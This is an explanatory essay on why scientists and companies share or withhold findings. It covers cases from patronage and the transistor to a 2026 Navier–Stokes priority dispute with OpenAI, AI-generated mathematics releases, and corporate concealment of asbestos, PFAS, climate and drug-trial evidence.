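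The economic historian Paul David, in *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (2008), attributes open science partly to patronage. Princes employed mathematicians and astronomers for prestige as well as practical use, but they could seldom judge their ability, especially as science became more mathematical. A scholar who published and answered challenges built a reputation among experts, which a prince could rely on without understanding the work. Because many courts competed for talent, scholars could also bargain for the freedom to publish. David's account explains the sharing of results better than the sharing of methods, since Tartaglia built a reputation by giving answers without revealing how he found them.

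### What races do to quality

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), tested whether competition to be first makes scientific work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each structure comes with standard measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the atoms and how well the model fits the data. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein in advance to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The structures predicted to attract the most attention drew the most competition, and teams finished them faster but at lower quality.

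To test whether important proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups set up to determine and release large numbers of structures. Researchers there had less to gain from being first, and the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in their work. This is good evidence that racing causes at least part of the problem. Structural biology has unusually clear measures, so it is hard to say how large the effect is in other fields. It also has an open archive, so other scientists can find a poor structure and redo it.

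### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 a race between mathematicians and an AI company raised most of these issues in one week. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions, and a mathematician can win two of them by finding a singularity in a fluid under a smooth outside force.

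Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, were looking for singularities of this forced kind. They started with the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. By Buckmaster's account it was a personal collaboration, and they used several companies' models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a computer-checked proof for Euler by 22 August but held it back because they wanted the first thing people read to be an argument a mathematician could follow.

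OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Institute offers $1 million each. They decided to try a new internal model on all the problems that were still open, with groups of AI agents working on different versions of each. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the unforced Euler equations, and the researchers then moved most of their resources to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents working on that problem found a forced singularity on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI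 executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians once it had the proof. It says it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority, and only then learned that their result was about Euler. Buckmaster, however, alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pushed during these talks to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" According to Scientific American, OpenAI has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI published its proof 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's work.

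Both sides agree that OpenAI started because of a rumour. The rumour was useful in itself, since it suggested that the problem was within reach. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI learned anything more. Buckmaster found it suspicious that the company had reached a forced singularity within days, because very few people were working in that direction. OpenAI answers that it assigned agents to all four versions of the problem. The approach was not secret either, so agents that could read the literature did not need a leak to find it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites.

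OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. But it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI holds the records. Oldenburg could read Huygens's letters too, but he didn't sell watches, whereas OpenAI was competing with the pair while selling them the tool they worked with.

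If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a hash of their proof on 22 August, they could have proved what they had and when. The hash would not have stopped OpenAI from racing them, and might even have fed the rumours. OpenAI eventually recognised their priority on the forced Euler equations anyway, but Buckmaster and Alpöge lost time. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of their papers, which he blamed on outside pressure. A computer had verified the Euler proof, but he said the write-up read more like a model's output than a paper by a person. Hill and Stein would predict this kind of damage.

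### Mathematicians object

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They object that companies treat the problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. Normally a community spends years discussing and simplifying a new proof until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists write that companies rush to announce results, which leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or to cite the people whose work they came from.

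More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. In June, the International Mathematical Union had endorsed an earlier call for action on the same subject, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The medallists called the matter urgent but proposed no rules for what a company should publish or when.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that their objections "will not age well". He argues that ideas about what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He says it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does with some human work.

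The comparison with the proof classifying finite simple groups is fair on size, but the people who wrote those thousands of pages understood their own parts and could answer questions about them. The nearest equivalent for an AI-generated proof is to question the model, which mathematicians can't do if the company keeps it private.

### 722 papers from a private model

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same internal model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but the company did not yet publish the solutions. This was a weaker commitment than an anagram, because nothing in it tied OpenAI to particular results. It was also unsettling for anyone in the middle of a long project, such as a doctoral student, who could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved their problem.

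OpenAI wanted advice on how to release the results and approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, who are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The group's members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, who publicly explained why he had not. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group is independent of OpenAI and that nobody else takes part in its discussions. He also mentions confidentiality requirements, so the advisers may know things about the results that they cannot tell other mathematicians.

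The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), on 29 September. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. A company that has significant results anyway should release them as soon as possible. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. Most of the advice concerns proofs that nobody understands yet. For these, the company should search the literature, cite earlier sources of the ideas even if its model found them independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper.

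OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results and that nearly all came from a single prompt to a single agent. The table uses that report and OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, to compare the release with some of the group's other requests.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
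|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Called it important to continue, and said it was working to release this model |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted ones |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised many of them and promised more |
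| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Fund work to understand the results, with independent non-profits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The number of attempts is one of the most useful figures in the release, because a reader who saw only the successes would think much more highly of the model. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. Companies rarely report the number of attempts in their safety tests.

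Some mathematicians rejected the whole exercise. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote that nobody in the field had asked for this work and that releasing over 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power". AHM (2026) also accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is accurate, but the advisory group also wanted existing results out quickly, and once OpenAI had them, withholding them would have left mathematicians working on solved problems. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI used private models to get the results. AGMAI warned that such models risk "creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", and publishing the results doesn't remove that risk.

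In this respect OpenAI is more like Tartaglia than a scientist publishing in a journal. It publishes solutions that anyone can check, which prove that it has a powerful method, but keeps the method secret. David's account of patronage suggests why a company would do this. Investors and customers can't easily judge a model's quality, but they can understand that it solved a problem nobody else could. OpenAI says it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on its models' progress, and it does not intend to claim the prize. The advisory group strongly recommends that companies stop using mathematical results as marketing.

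### What machine-checked proof changes

For most of history, a false proof survived until a reader with enough skill and patience found the mistake. Lean largely removes the need for that reader. A small core program checks each step against fixed logical rules, and anyone can rerun the check with little effort. The result doesn't depend on the company's reputation or on how the model found the proof. In the earlier bridge example, two hundred engineers could all miss an error because they had learned the same false assumption, but such an assumption wouldn't make a proof checker miss an error in the steps of an argument.

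Lean can confirm only what someone has written in Lean, so people still have to read the theorem's statement and check that its definitions mean what they expect. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This is convenient for programming, but it could make a carelessly worded theorem true only because of that convention. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so it is much easier for an expert to inspect. AGMAI asks companies to supply the statement in a separate file so that others can confirm that the formal proof establishes the intended result.

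Human readers still have to check the OpenAI manuscripts that have no Lean version. OpenAI warns that some of these could have issues. It promises to fix errors quickly and keep every earlier version public, which would let outsiders see what went wrong. Constantin reports that a mathematician who worked on Navier–Stokes doubts that OpenAI properly checked all of the results. The 722 papers arrived on one day, and too few people are willing to read them. An earlier set, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was easier to check because it covered only ten problems, people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and each argument came with a Lean certificate.

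A proof checker can't establish who deserves credit, so it would accept the Navier–Stokes proof whether or not OpenAI had cited Córdoba and his colleagues. It also doesn't explain why a theorem is true, which matters most to the medallists.

The method works because everything that matters to a proof's correctness is on the page. That isn't true of a company's claim that its model is safe, which also depends on any test results the company left out.

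## Why did some corporate laboratories publish their research?

In the twentieth century, companies such as AT&T and IBM ran laboratories that published important physics, even though publishing a discovery brings credit to the scientist and mostly informs the company's rivals. They published when they expected to gain more than they gave away, and usually only after applying for a patent.

### What a company gains from publishing

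*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and sorts companies' incentives to publish into five groups: getting access to outside knowledge, hiring and keeping researchers, supporting a patent strategy, building a reputation, and helping to sell products.

The simplest reason was hiring. Scientists like publishing, partly for its own sake and partly for their careers, and economists have found that some accept lower pay for the right to do it. A company that forbids publication has to pay more or hire people who care less about it.

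Patents make publishing safer. A patent publicly describes an invention and lets its owner stop others from using it for a fixed period (17 years from issue in the US until the 1990s). A company that has already filed loses little more by publishing a paper. Filing first matters because a published description can prevent anyone from patenting the idea. Some companies therefore publish inventions they don't plan to patent, so that rivals can't patent them.

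A company can also profit from what outsiders do with its results. In 1986 two IBM researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) estimates that the 16 IBM patents citing their paper directly were worth $146 million to the company. Another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion, cite outside research that built on the paper, though that research accounts for only part of their value.

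IBM's discovery was exceptional, and promising findings attract both outsiders and company money, so the example can't show that outside interest causes a company to invest. Shvadron therefore used the fact that a paper in a print journal got more attention, whatever its merits, if it happened to share an issue with famous authors. Among US public companies between 1990 and 2012, those whose papers drew more follow-on research for this reason went on to invest more in science, do better at patenting and keep more of their researchers. The benefits were larger where a company held patents and had its own researchers in the field.

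Outside attention also helps managers judge their own scientists' work. Shvadron cites a former employee of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, who claimed that Google for a time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition. The former employee thought internal panels had limited ability to judge research quality. A company that stops publishing loses this check on its mistakes.

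### The transistor

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the US telephone network. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain at Bell Labs built the first transistor, a small solid device that could replace the bulky vacuum tubes used to amplify and switch electric current.

Bell Labs at first kept the transistor secret. *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002) reports that Mervin Kelly, one of the laboratory's leaders, copied the procedures of the wartime atomic bomb project. He declared the invention "Bell Labs confidential", gave it the code name "Surface States Project" and told its inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, to drop everything else and work on patent applications. William Shockley, who worked with them, wanted a patent on his own idea of controlling the current with an electric field,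 but the lawyers found that Julius Lilienfeld had patented that idea in 1930. Bell based its application on Bardeen and Brattain's design instead.

The inventors could not publish for six months and worried that someone would beat them to it. In January 1948 Seymour Benzer, a physicist in a rival group, suggested to Brattain that somebody should put a second contact on the germanium, close to the first, which was nearly the transistor. Brattain replied that it might be a very good experiment and quickly walked away.

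Bell also worried that the armed forces would classify the device. A week before the press conference, research director Ralph Bown demonstrated it to a group of officers. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), he deliberately did not ask their permission, so that they would have to raise any objection themselves. Nobody did, and Bell announced the transistor on 30 June 1948.

For several years Bell was much more open about what the transistor did than about how to make one. In September 1951 about 300 people attended a symposium at Bell Labs that was open only to US citizens with military clearance. An engineer from Hughes recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell saved its manufacturing secrets for companies that licensed the patents. Bell explained the manufacturing to those companies in April 1952, in a nine-day course that included a tour of Western Electric's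 transistor factory. A licence required a $25,000 advance on royalties. PBS's *Sharing the Technology* puts the number of buyers at 26, while the Computer History Museum's *1952* puts it at 40. They included Texas Instruments, then a small firm. Sony took a licence in 1953 and had an international hit with a pocket radio a few years later.

Bell had two reasons to be generous. In January 1949 the US government had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, and AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. The engineer Jack Morton also argued that Bell would learn from other companies' improvements. Bell was well placed to benefit, because better transistors improved its telephone network and most of its customers could not buy telephone service from anyone else.

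### What followed the 1956 consent decree

The lawsuit ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, without royalties. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used the decree to measure what happens when a dominant company loses control of its inventions. It matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents held by others that came from the same year and technical field and had as many citations before 1949. Later patents have to cite the ones they build on, so citations by other companies are a rough measure of follow-on invention. The two groups were cited at about the same rate until 1954, when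 Bell offered to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. From 1955, the Bell patents were cited more often. The paper estimates that they received 17% more citations than they would have without the decree, or about 0.135 per patent each year instead of 0.115.

Young and small inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor who could now use the patents had hardly anyone to sell to.

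The patents had been public all along, so the 17% measures the value of permission to use an invention, not of learning about it. The transistor licences are a better test of the effect of teaching. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) used a similar comparison and found that citations to Bell's transistor patents rose by about 135% after the 1952 symposium. Removing the royalties in 1956 added little. Nagler and his coauthors acknowledge that a once-in-a-century invention has no good comparison group, that the licences may only have made later inventions happen sooner, and that they can't fully separate the symposium's effect from the licences'.

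Neither study shows that forced sharing is harmless to the company that has to share. Regulators allowed AT&T a set return on its investment, so its telephone customers paid for much of the research whether or not the patents earned anything. The decree also kept AT&T out of the industries where most of the new invention took place. A company that depended on income from its inventions would have had more to lose, and might have invented less afterward.

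### Celera's genes

The race to sequence the human genome offers a way to weigh that risk. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, released its data freely. Celera, a private firm, hoped to earn money from the sequences it read first. Its contracts let academics look at the data but required companies to pay to use them in products. Celera lost control of each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, up to two years later.

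Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared genes that Celera had controlled with genes that were public from the start, and found 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development on Celera's genes. This is a large reduction for such a short period of control. A later study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had no effect on follow-on research, so patents seem to have been less harmful. One possible reason is that patenting a gene makes its sequence public, whereas Celera's contracts restricted the data.

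Williams measured how much control reduced follow-on work once the sequences existed. The traditional case for exclusivity is that some discoveries would not be made without it. If a discovery would lead to follow-on work worth 100 when everyone could use it freely, and control reduces that by a quarter, the work is worth 75 under control. If the company would have made the discovery without control with probability p, the expected value without control is 100p, so control is better for society whenever p is below 0.75.

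For Celera's genes, p was close to 1, because the public project sequenced them soon afterwards. Celera contributed by sequencing them sooner and, many people think, by speeding up the public project. The argument is much stronger for research that nobody else is funding.

### Theranos and the untested device

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) noted that the business press had covered the company widely but that the peer-reviewed literature contained nothing about its technology. He found two papers by its employees, both on other subjects. BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research* reports that the company's lawyer then asked him for a retraction. Theranos said it had to withhold its data to protect trade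 secrets.

Customers could not check the device by buying a test either. Theranos ran many tests on conventional machines, so a doctor who compared its results with another laboratory's would not have known which technology she was checking. The claim began to collapse in October 2015, when The Wall Street Journal published an investigation that relied on former employees. The following year Theranos corrected many past results. Simply Statistics' *Update on Theranos* (2016) reports that one doctor had sent a patient to the emergency room because of an abnormal reading that was normal in the corrected report. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

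IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy* (2019) blames the Theranos scandal on greed, hubris and denial rather than on trade secret law, and argues that most companies combine secrecy with proper oversight. This defence of the law is partly right. A competitor would have needed the design to copy Theranos's machine, but an independent laboratory needed only the machine and some blood to test it. Theranos could have published its accuracy figures without revealing much about how the device worked. But it could cite trade secrecy as a respectable reason to refuse, and investors accepted that reason for years.

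### The transformer

Google's experience with the transformer shows how publishing a successful design can help a company's competitors. In August 2017 *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) announced the design on Google's research blog and reported that it translated English into German better than earlier kinds of neural network. Google benefited from the design, and by 2019 its search engine was using a transformer to interpret queries. But OpenAI built its GPT models on the same design, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* (Márquez).

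Publishing the transformer paper only partly explains Google's trouble. Google had the same design, far more money and a five-year head start. Its co-founder Sergey Brin has since admitted that it invested too little after the paper came out (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper*, 2025). The design might not have stayed secret anyway, since all eight researchers who wrote the paper had left Google by 2023, several of them to start AI companies.

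The main difference from Bell is who used the invention. Sony's radios took no customers from AT&T, while people could ask ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. Google's later behaviour fits this explanation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents some evidence that AI companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind later put an embargo on its strategic papers.

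### Do the old incentives still work?

Frontier AI researchers come from a field that publishes, so companies should still have a reason to be open if they want to recruit them. But companies can offer very large sums instead, and publishing lets rivals see whom to hire. Shvadron found that follow-on research helped companies keep their staff, but his data end in 2012, before AI companies began bidding for the same small group of people.

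Patents protect AI methods poorly. US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which rules out many algorithms, and patents on the others are hard to enforce because copying is hard to detect. Bell could buy a competitor's transistor and take it apart to see whether it copied Bell's design, but an AI company can use a rival's training method inside its own data centre and sell only the model's answers, so the rival cannot easily check.

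Antitrust pressure worked on Bell because it made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment and the government was threatening to break it up. Frontier AI companies have strong competitors, so they are less obvious targets. The Bell decree also suggests that free licences achieve little in a market that the dominant company still controls. An AI start-up with a free licence to a training method would still need enough computing power to use it.

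The chance to earn money from related products has survived best as an incentive to publish. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) argues that a company can afford to share a widely useful model if it makes its money from specialised products built on top. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a Meta employee explains that the company promotes its Llama models for use on other firms' devices, from phones to medical equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to their models, so giving away the models or the methods for building them would cost them much more.

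AI companies also have a stronger reason for secrecy because competitors can use published research sooner. Bell's licensees needed a nine-day course and then had to build factories, while an AI company can try a published algorithm in its next training run. But secrets may leak almost as fast. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), several researchers doubt that laboratories could keep an advantage to themselves, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets, and others make the same discoveries. California, where many of the companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Secrecy may therefore preserve a lead for only a few months, but companies in such a close race will value even that highly.

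The case for letting companies keep their training methods secret is stronger than it was for Celera's genes. No public project trains models at the same scale and releases the results, and private investors who put in billions of dollars expect some advantage in return. But several companies are working on the same problems, so if one of them did not find a method, another probably would. Nobody has a good estimate of p for frontier AI.

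## How did companies conceal hazards they had found?

Some companies hid what they knew about the harm their products could do by leaving studies unpublished or publishing only the favourable ones, funding research under contracts that let them decide which results were published, and settling lawsuits on terms that discouraged further claims. Some publicly disputed findings that their own scientists accepted. We know about much of this because lawsuits forced companies to hand over their files, so the record is fullest for companies that were sued.

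### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers used in insulation and brake linings. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs). British doctors were writing about asbestosis by the 1920s.

In 1935 an editor of the American trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to publish an article on asbestosis, according to a 1978 news story that Common Dreams (2024) reproduces. Simpson wrote about the request to Vandiver Brown, an attorney at Johns-Manville, another manufacturer. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," he said, as quoted in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of industry letters. He added that the magazine had been "very decent" about not reprinting British articles.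 The two men agreed that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity", according to *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, a history podcast episode.

The same episode describes how the first American asbestos lawsuit ended. Anna Pirskowski and ten other workers sued in 1929 and eventually shared $30,000, or about $2,700 each. As part of the deal, their lawyer had to give up asbestos cases, so future claimants lost the help of a lawyer with experience in bringing them.

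In November 1936, nine companies, including Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville, agreed to fund animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. They paid about $5,000 a year. The podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* reports that the contract gave the sponsors ownership of the results and allowed publication only "if deemed desirable".

The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told the sponsors in 1943 that he had found tumours in nine of 11 mice that had inhaled chrysotile, a common type of asbestos. That was about six times the usual rate in the laboratory's mice, according to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995), which reprints Gardner's notes. The sample was tiny, and Gardner had no unexposed group from the same period for comparison. In three of the nine mice, the only tumour he noted was a small adenoma, which is benign,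 but another mouse had a large lung tumour that had spread to its liver and spleen. Gardner wanted to repeat the experiment with better controls, and if he had been free to publish, other laboratories could have repeated it too.

Gardner died in 1946, leaving a manuscript. Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had described one of the first American cases of lung cancer with asbestosis, recommended publishing it unchanged. In October 1948 one of the sponsors wrote to Brown that the report belonged to the companies that had paid for it. He wanted the paragraph on tumours removed because the experiments were inconclusive. That was a fair criticism of the evidence, but a possible cause of cancer is worth reporting before anyone has proved it. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, published a shortened version in 1951 that left out the cancers in the mice.

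Gerrit Schepers, who later ran the laboratory, first went there in 1949 to find out for the South African government whether chrysotile caused cancer. He found slides of the mouse tumours and a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers with lung cancer or mesothelioma. He then visited two company doctors in Quebec. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees and had never heard of the other 11 cases. The mining association's attorney, Ivan Sabourin, had taken those cases to Gardner in confidence. Sabourin was also collecting cases among retired workers, because asbestos workers had begun to demand compensation. Cancers from asbestos usually take decades to appear, so the cases Sabourin kept were more informative than those the doctors saw among current employees, who were the least likely to have these cancers.

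Schepers told the doctors and Sabourin about the mice. When he returned to Saranac, the slides were missing from the files and Vorwald rebuked him for talking. Brown later asked him to withdraw his report to the South African government. When Schepers refused, Brown flew to South Africa to try to retrieve it.

Vorwald ran the larger mouse experiment that Gardner had designed. After 14 months, 17 of 179 exposed mice (9.5%) had tumours, compared with 10 of 181 unexposed mice (5.5%), a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of the experiment, the exposed mice had 5.7 times the tumour rate of the others, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Schepers urged Vorwald to publish once his contract no longer prevented it, but Vorwald never did. He had spent almost three decades as an expert witness for the asbestos industry.

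Schepers told this story more than forty years later, in reply to a critic who doubted that the mouse tumours were malignant. Nobody could produce the missing slides, and some details come only from his memory. But the sponsors' letter confirms that they wanted the tumour findings removed.

The companies could not keep the hazard secret everywhere. In 1947 Britain's chief inspector of factories reported lung or pleural cancer in 13.2% of people with asbestosis, ten times the share among people with silicosis, another dust disease. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 632 American insulation workers. They had traced the workers through a union that kept its own records, so they did not need the companies' permission. Forty-five of the workers had died of lung or pleural cancer, when about seven such deaths would have been expected.

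*The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) blames the asbestos industry and many of its insurers for delaying warnings while millions of workers breathed the dust and hundreds of thousands died. Concealment can't account for all of those deaths, since American officials could have acted on the British report, though few factory workers would have read it.

Simpson's letters reached the public in the late 1970s because a lawyer, Ron Motley, found them listed in an evidence log in an open court file. A judge who reviewed the letters wrote that the industry had played down the danger "for fear of the promotion of lawsuits". Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) argues that under today's rules a court would probably have sealed the letters.

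### PFAS

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in nature. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, fabrics and firefighting foam. DuPont used one of them, PFOA (also called C8), to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and 3M supplied the PFOA for many years.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents, mostly from DuPont, with the published research on PFAS. The lawyer Robert Bilott obtained the documents, which date from 1961 to 2006, by suing DuPont. In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology found that chemicals used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found the PFAS compound C8 highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 two dogs died after a single dose of a closely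 related salt.

These experiments did not show that traces in drinking water would harm anyone. The results from DuPont's own workforce should have worried the company more. In 1978 its physician reported high liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, in an "unusually large percentage" of employees who worked near Teflon, nearly four times the rate in a comparison group elsewhere in the company. DuPont had two outside laboratories repeat the tests. Their measurements followed the same pattern, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont did not hide or change any measurements, but after seeing the results it chose the more permissive definition and decided that it had no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

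DuPont then asked about its workers' pregnancies. Two of eight babies had birth defects affecting the eyes, and a 3M study found eye changes in the fetuses of rats given C8. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. In April 1981 it prepared an answer for employees: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." That was narrowly defensible, because two cases can't prove a cause. But an employee who read it would not have learned about the two cases, so she could not have decided how worried to be.

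US law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn of a substantial risk from a chemical. In 1991 DuPont decided that it had nothing to report because "no health hazards exist based on the information we have". In 2000 a local water utility told its customers that their water contained C8, and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's own exposure limits protected them. The utility had little other information because little research was public.

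The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004, using evidence that had emerged from a lawsuit over contaminated land. DuPont paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.2 million on environmental projects. It was the largest civil penalty the agency had obtained under environmental law, but it equaled about six days of the company's revenue from C8. The public learned more about C8's health effects through a different settlement, which paid for a panel of independent scientists who, from 2011, linked the chemical to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other conditions.

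Gaber and her colleagues overstate the delay when they say the companies knew of the danger forty years before public health researchers did. They compare an early finding about toxicity with later evidence of disease in people. Other scientists had published evidence of liver damage in animals by the 1980s. 3M's medical director reported in 1980 that its workers had fluorochemicals in their blood, though he concluded that the chemicals did no harm. The thirty-nine documents come from one lawyer's cases, so they can't show how the companies handled most of their research. They do show that DuPont had warnings about its employees' health and did not pass them on.

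Gaber and colleagues call this concealment "the production of silence", and it included leaving questions unstudied. 3M's researchers had found PFAS in fish by the 1970s. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a 2026 review, notes that the companies did little to investigate the risks despite this early knowledge.

### ExxonMobil

Silence is less useful to a company once independent scientists are studying the same hazard. The company may then try to cast doubt on their findings. The asbestos industry hired consultants to do this, according to *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*.

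The oil company Exxon had good information about climate change while it was raising doubts in public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected all available projections that the company's scientists made or recorded between 1977 and 2003. Most of them accurately predicted the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government researchers. In PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran says that Exxon publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models. ExxonMobil says its critics have accused it falsely.

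Universities and governments were publishing climate projections similar to Exxon's, so climate change itself was not a secret. Exxon concealed how far its own scientists agreed with the published projections. We can't tell from the comparison which executives read the company's projections or believed them, and nobody in 1980 could have known how accurate they would prove. But Exxon had no scientific basis for treating outside models as unusually unreliable when its own produced much the same results.

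### Measuring selective publication

Court files can't show how common concealment is, but it is easier to count in drug trials. A company that wants US approval for a drug must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance and specify how it will measure and analyse the results. It must later report those results, including the raw data, whether or not they favour the drug.

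In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used FDA reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. They then searched medical journals for each trial.

| FDA's judgement | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive, despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
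|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) seemed positive, but the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

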